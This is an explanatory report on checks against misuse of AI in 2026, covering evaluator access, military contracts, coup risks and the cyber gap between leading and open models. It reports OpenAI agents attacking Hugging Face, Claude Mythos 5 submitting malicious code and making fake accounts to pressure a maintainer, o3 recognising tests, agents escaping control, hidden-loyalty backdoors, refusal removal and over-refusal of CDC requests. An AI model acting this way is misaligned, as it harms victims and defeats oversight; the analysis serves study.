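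A company can also profit from reporting a problem. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive argued that AI safety would be solved in the open and with broad access to AI, which is what his company sells. OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models. These interests don't make the companies' account of the attack wrong, and the matching credentials are good evidence for it.

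### Evaluators and who lets them in

Third-party evaluators have less reason than rivals to stay quiet about a shared problem or to exaggerate one, but only a few have examined frontier systems in depth. Besides METR, the best known are Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other governments have similar institutes. An international network of these institutes started in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members.

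Their resources differ greatly. In 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the team that became its institute, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, and Apollo Research began with philanthropic grants. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. Even an evaluator that refuses fees may therefore find it hard to work without a developer's help.

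Most access of this kind is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the American institute test their models before and after release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information for a pilot study. PulseAugur's summary of the results, *METR*, reports that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations outside human control, but could not have kept them going against serious security measures. In October 2026, after three weeks of testing, METR reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps.

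Access to a model's reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a test result. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized the tests as tests, which accounted for part of the improvement. An evaluator who saw only the model's actions would have overestimated how well the training worked.

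Evaluators can also cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, where a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test without its usual safeguards, and the model took unauthorized actions on real websites. The institute later said the model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

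Good access also let the institute replay the scenario from that incident with small changes to find out what affected the model's behavior. Telling Claude that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Journalists or customers who came across the fake accounts could not have run that experiment.

### OpenAI's dismissals and the September promises

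Evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's employees. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand the agents' behavior and how the company had assembled its data. Staff can also tell an outsider which records to ask for, but they need to believe they can do this without losing their jobs.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides' accounts, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of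 communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information even when it works with an evaluator, but it can also use a rule against sharing that information to punish employees for conversations it dislikes. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Whistleblower protections would not remove that caution if staff were unsure whether the law covered them.

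The dismissals came less than a month after the heads of both companies had promised evaluators more access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in September to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position in general terms, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but said details remained to be worked out.

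Permanent access would fix several of the problems Wijk and colleagues had. Evaluators already at OpenAI in June could have asked about the first alert during the test, instead of reconstructing events from files the company picked out weeks later. They also would not have had to negotiate each new visit. They might not have understood the alert better than the on-call staff, but it would have helped that they did not report to the people running the test.

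So far, the published investigations at OpenAI have been temporary, lasting six days for the Hugging Face attack and three weeks for monitoring. Anthropic had started sharing transcripts with METR before Amodei made his promise. Employee-level access would go further if evaluators kept it after publishing something the company disliked, but both promises are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them.

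## Does one organization's refusal stop a harmful use?

Detecting a harmful use of AI doesn't stop it unless someone withholds an input it needs. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Three rival developers had accepted broader terms by the end of April, and by September the military had moved most of its classified work to other models. Customers also had other suppliers to turn to after Google's refusal in 2018 and Microsoft's in 2025. Soldiers, officials and engineers have sometimes been harder to replace because rulers need so many of them, but AI may be able to do their work.

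### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets without a person involved.

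Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Anthropic would have needed a whistleblower or a journalist to learn of a breach.

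In fall 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons by themselves and that surveillance law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

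### The government's answer

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of sensitive military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

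Anthropic refused on February 26 and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

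### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own classified deal on the day of Trump's order. xAI agreed to "all lawful use" as well, and Google joined them in late April. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared the terms with help from legal experts. The table shows these terms next to the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

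| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | None where law or department policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own |
| Google | A statement that the models should not be used for it | A similar statement, unless people have appropriate oversight | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

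OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its contract protects people better than Anthropic's did. OpenAI keeps the models on cloud servers, where it can run its own safety filters, and involves staff with security clearances. The limit on surveillance in the table comes from wording that OpenAI and the department added on March 2. By then, OpenAI's employees and customers had protested the deal, and Sam Altman later apologized for it, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

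The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof of the protections in its Pentagon contract, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called its claim about surveillance misleading at best. Part of the problem is that the contract permits "all lawful purposes" and defines several limits through existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate. OpenAI says the contract fixes those laws as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits.

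Google's terms are even weaker. Experts told Nolan that its statements about surveillance and weapons create no enforceable duty. But Google had turned down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February the company left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges to the two designations go to different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government in public. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials wrote to Amodei that the two sides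 were "very close" to a contract.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not enforce its restrictions. She wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor, so even a complete victory in court would not have stopped the military from buying the same service elsewhere.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive is no defense. Anthropic could not switch off a Claude model the military already had, but it shaped each new version's behavior through training, and the military would need new versions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate"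 implies deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the precedent troubling for government contractors generally. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the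 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal changed and what it cost

The refusal mainly caused delay. Before the break, a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to play down the loss.

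Anthropic also lost some of its future leverage. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. It now has several, so the next developer to refuse will be easier to replace.

Nobody has shown publicly that the military used a replacement model for either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is right, Anthropic refused a use the department was not planning, and the refusal mattered mostly as a precedent. It did draw attention to the issue, which may be why OpenAI added wording on surveillance. Congress had passed no limits of its own, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described it as far from doing so.

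Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. On March 26, Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing, which limited the damage, and Anthropic still led its competitors in revenue in July. A contractor that sold mainly to the government might have gone out of business.

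Other developers could not replace Anthropic for every use. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration defended the designation while trying to adopt Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to counter cyber threats. A developer with a clear lead is harder to replace, so concentration can make a single refusal more effective, provided the leader is the one refusing.

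### Project Maven and the Israeli surveillance archive

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The program continued, and Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's part. Palantir's Maven system later ran on Claude. When Anthropic refused the new terms, Maven's users switched to ChatGPT and Grok. After the 2018 protests, Google published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025, and its Gemini models are now available on classified networks too.

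Microsoft's refusal came after a newspaper investigation. In August 2025, The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed the military's use of its products earlier that year and reported finding no evidence of harm, but it could not see everything its customers did. After a new review, it announced in September that it had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

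By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that it took them out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings went. The newspaper later reported that Israel's separate cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids them to restrict how the government uses their services. If so, the government had secured protection against refusal in advance, as the Pentagon did with "all lawful uses".

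The suppliers in all three cases were substitutes, so one refusal was not enough to stop the buyer. The Pentagon's case also shows a weakness in the formula for substitutes, which treats the suppliers' decisions as independent. If each of four developers refuses with probability 0.8, all four refuse 41 percent of the time. But if the buyer punishes the first to refuse, and the other three then each refuse with probability 0.3, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 2 percent. One person involved in the Pentagon's dispute acknowledged to Axios that the dispute was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers.

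### Why rulers have needed many hands

Google gave in to its employees in 2018 because it needed them. About 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against its 2026 deal, but the company went ahead. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that executives think AI may be able to replace engineers. Google had also shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organize.

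States have always needed many people to carry out large-scale coercion, and each of them can refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly. Rulers who expect this may avoid giving some orders, so this risk can limit them even when nobody visibly refuses. Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970) that even a tyrant needs helpers and that only robot soldiers could change this.

AI can greatly reduce the labor surveillance requires. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. A single Claude subscriber built the Malian platform, which covers 25 million SIM cards. Its operators still need people to make arrests, but they need far fewer to listen to calls and write reports, so there are fewer people who might object.

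One person's refusal does not always stop a harmful order, because someone else may be willing to carry it out. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that the president had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not complied. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in May 1989, the Chinese army removed him, and his troops advanced under other officers.

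Refusal stops an operation when there aren't enough people to replace those who refuse. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 soldiers for a crackdown and has 1,200. The crackdown fails if more than 200 soldiers, or about 17 percent, refuse. If machines do the work of 900 soldiers, the ruler needs only 100, and more than 1,100, or about 92 percent, must refuse before the crackdown fails. Automation can therefore make this check much weaker long before it can replace every soldier.

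### How AI could enable a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It covers military coups, elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power, and groups that build a new armed force with AI and robots. It identifies three developments that would make such attempts easier.

The first is a workforce that obeys one person. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems in the name of efficiency or national defense, and make those systems answer only to the head of state. The leader could do this openly, and each replacement might look reasonable. By the time the leader gave an illegal order, the people who would have refused it might no longer hold the jobs.

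A hidden loyalty is harder to notice. A model has one when someone has deliberately trained it to serve a particular person's interests while seeming to serve its users. An executive at a frontier developer might once have needed a team of engineers to build one and keep quiet about it. If AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could have them build it instead, and they could pass the loyalty on to each new model they help train. Government agencies and armed forces might adopt the models after ordinary testing, and the loyalty could stay inactive until a crisis. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not step in, so the loyal systems would not have to make up the whole army.

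No one has found a hidden loyalty of this kind in a deployed system, but researchers have practiced looking for something similar. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. An executive who controlled the training data could make the search harder than it was in that experiment.

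The last development is exclusive access. A developer whose best models are far ahead of everyone else's could let a few people use them to plan a campaign, break into computers or design weapons, while everyone who might resist had only weaker models. Outsiders might not know that the better models existed. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions, auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying military AI systems from more than one provider. They also want limits so that no single person commands enough military AI to carry out a coup.

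The argument depends on abilities that AI systems don't yet have. Current agents can do long software tasks, but no government runs its army or civil service with them. Planting a hidden loyalty would also require more reliable control over training than developers have today. An executive who tried it might get behavior that nobody wanted, as OpenAI did from its agents.

### Models that refuse

If AI replaces people who could refuse, developers could train the AI to refuse instead. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it tries to train into its models. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should consider whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by looking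 at whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. In the most extreme and obvious cases, Claude must refuse without exception.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent of Claude's constitution, relies more on a ranking of instructions. It includes rules from OpenAI that neither businesses nor users can override. It lists mass surveillance and persecution among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. It also tells models not to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, for example by reporting a user to the authorities. Claude's constitution likewise favors refusal over more drastic action. That caution is sensible while models make mistakes, but it means that a refusing model replaces only part of what a dissenting official can do, since the official can also warn people.

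Training does not yet make AI models reliably refuse harmful tasks. Claude helped build the Malian platform, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite recognizing that it was unethical. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) found that the language models it tested were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat, though those models are now old and the cheating was over small sums.

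Models also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Developers need to be able to correct such mistakes, but they could use the same ability to remove a refusal that was protecting people.

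### A thousand copies, one decision

Copies of one AI model have the same weights and training, so if one copy finds an illegal order acceptable, the others probably will too. Soldiers given the same order each decide separately, and because they have different families, religions and experiences, some will see what others miss. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that the choices of Claude's copies are highly correlated and that their mistakes can compound.

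Suppose each of a thousand soldiers independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing a harmful order. About 100 will refuse, and the number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose a thousand copies of one model replace the soldiers, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model's training has made it refuse such orders. Either all the copies will refuse or none will. The average number of refusals is still 100, but there is a 90 percent chance that no copy will dissent and alert anyone else.

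Copies can still behave differently, because a model's output is partly random and depends on the details of the request. That variation usually helps the person giving the orders, who can try again after a refusal. A soldier who has refused remembers the request and may talk about it, while a new copy of a model has no memory of earlier attempts. If a model complies with a forbidden request 5 percent of the time, someone who makes 45 independent attempts has a 90 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

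Having every copy of a model make the same decision can also be better than having many people decide separately. If developers could make a model reliably refuse illegal orders, a leader could not look for more obedient copies, and an entire automated force would stop at once. Human armies rarely refuse together, and some coups have happened because officers refused to obey an elected government. The danger is that the whole force's behavior would then depend on one training process and whoever controls it.

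Buying AI systems from several developers divides that decision again. This helps most if a coup would need systems from all of them, but it can backfire if one developer's systems would be enough. That is a reason to combine a rule requiring multiple providers with a limit on how much military power depends on any one model.

### Mandate, compulsion and physical force

Many people object to private companies making these decisions because voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. He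 also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry that it would object to the next one.

Declining to supply a service is different from forbidding the government to obtain it. The department could still buy from others, and did. The disagreement is sharper when no other supplier is good enough, because the company's decision then determines what the government can do. It also depends on whether existing law reflects a democratic choice about AI. If Congress had debated mass analysis of purchased data and allowed it, Anthropic would have been setting its judgment against that of elected representatives. But if the practice is legal only because Congress wrote the law before AI made it possible, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves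 the decision to officials.

Governments can also use the law to override a refusal. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, perhaps because it had other vendors. The appeals court's reasoning could also make refusal by models harder, because the court treated a developer's power to shape a model through training as a risk in itself. A developer that trained a model to refuse certain lawful orders might receive the same designation.

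Someone who has a model's weights may not need the developer's help to stop it from refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity in each model largely controlled whether it refused. With that pattern removed, the models answered harmful requests they had declined before and kept most of their other abilities. A government that seized a developer's weights could try the same thing, but it would still need skilled people, who could refuse, unless AI could do that job too.

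The strongest limit on this argument is that physical force still depends on people, who have to guard prisoners, repair drones and keep data centers supplied with power. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run inside a device like a drone. The work AI can already take over is mostly desk work, such as listening to recordings, writing software and choosing whom to investigate. So analysts and engineers are likely to lose their power to refuse well before soldiers and police officers do.

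## Can other actors counter a system that has gone wrong?

Whoever controls the machines an AI system runs on can usually stop it, even if it is far more capable than any system they have. Everyone else has to protect their own property, which can require tools nearly as good as the attacker's. In 2026 most defenders' tools were only months behind the best, but a few months could make a great difference to what a model could do.

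### Stopping a system without a better one

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government didn't need its own AI to do this. Such an order works on any model, however capable, if the developer obeys and nobody else has a copy, and it works whether or not the government is right. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

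A cloud company can also turn off a server, and a power company can cut off a data center, whatever is running there. But they have to know which machines to turn off. According to Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July worked from many short-lived computing environments and switched between the public internet services they used to direct the attack.

Hugging Face still stopped the attack because it controlled the targeted machines. It closed the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected computers and canceled the stolen credentials. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 helped its staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, although the US government's testing center, CAISI, rated that model significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models. Weaker AI was good enough for the investigation, but by then the agents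 had spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's systems and had reached internal data.

None of these methods works well against a model running on machines that a hostile actor controls, as with the surveillance platform in Mali. Potential victims then have to find and fix their own weaknesses before the attacker finds them. If the attacker's model is better than theirs, it may find weaknesses they missed.

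### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of cyber ability into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. That puts OpenAI roughly four months behind Anthropic, but the margins of error overlap, so the true gap may be much smaller.

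Open-weight models are further behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using the newer GLM-5.3. AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made.

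Outsiders know least about the gap between released and unreleased models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with extra safeguards, nine weeks later on June 9. But some companies had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a measurement of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

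### How a lag of months becomes a gap in ability

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast models improve. If some measure of ability doubles every *D* months, a developer *L* months behind has models that are weaker by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. With a lag of six months, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three months. A rival that stays exactly six months behind therefore falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up.

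Epoch AI found that in early 2026, open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on a general index of ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On particular tasks, ability can rise much more suddenly. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic's previous flagship, released about two months earlier, had produced two.

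The gap can also disappear on easier tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests. Much everyday work may also be too easy to reveal a difference between models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the leading open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. A defender with a six-month-old model is at the greatest disadvantage in the hardest work, such as finding a flaw that experts have missed for decades.

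### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, because it considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair it before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

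By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies using a publicly available Claude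 model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they had staff who could change the code immediately.

Defenders can gain more from faster repairs than from a better model for finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and attackers find each one with probability 0.5. If defenders have equally good tools and fix everything they find in time, attackers are left with 25 usable flaws. If defenders have a better model that finds 90 percent of the flaws, attackers are left with 5. But if defenders have the better model and fix only one in seven of the flaws they find, roughly the share that the maintainers had fixed by May, attackers are left with about 44.

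Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs into working exploits on its own. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The repairs it used were already public but had not yet reached users.

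### What outside reviewers found

Outside tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

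The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that recorded serious flaws in the software of 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits also let organizations search much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when tested on curl, a widely used data transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools.

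Schneier and Lie complained in April that Anthropic had published its successes but not its rate of false alarms. The figures from May partly fill that gap, showing that about 9 percent of the flaws reviewers checked were not real.

### A head start for some defenders

Glasswing is meant to give defenders better AI than attackers can get. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank IAPS, calls this approach "differential access". Not every defender needs access to the AI, because one repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. The advantage is temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

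Some important defenders missed the first part of that head start. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, had no access to Mythos, although some other agencies did. CISA had access by June, but Defense One (2026) described a lack of guidance on how to use the model. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank urged the European Union to demand access because European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had Mythos. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care.

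Schneier and Lie argue that even fifty well-chosen companies cannot replace the whole research community. Mythos is probably weakest on unusual software, such as the software used in medical devices, industrial equipment and regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness, while the defenders who know it best might have no access to the model. Schneier and Lie also object to a private company deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first.

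Relying on one supplier is risky too. The order of June 12 cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, including defenders'. About 100 American organizations got it back a few days before the government lifted the order on June 30, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before restoring it to other partners at home and abroad. Switching to another American developer might not have helped much, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

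In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that company programs are too limited and that the US government should lead a larger one. A government program could reach more American defenders, but judging by the June order, foreign defenders would still have reason to worry. Access alone also does little for an organization with no security staff. The researchers who coined "differential access" argue in Lawfare that neither Anthropic's narrow program nor OpenAI's broader one has a concrete plan for the defenders who need help most. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list of partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

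### The case for spreading capability

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the broadest argument for spreading defensive technology in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make people easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, an approach he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to keep order, and so less reason to fear what it might do. Buterin considers giving a small group control of AI for safety's sake dangerous in itself, because the group could become impossible to remove.

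Advocates of open-weight models apply similar reasoning to AI, and some also hope that open publication will end the race between developers. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it if a supplier refuses service or a government intervenes. Safeguards on leading American models hindered an investigation by Hugging Face, so it advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

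The number of potential victims is another reason for wide access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. No company can vet that many applicants quickly, and any that are left out could be attacked.

### The case against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, describes a situation in which spreading capability would be disastrous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home from ordinary materials. If each of a million people had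 a one-in-a-million chance of using such a weapon, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent.

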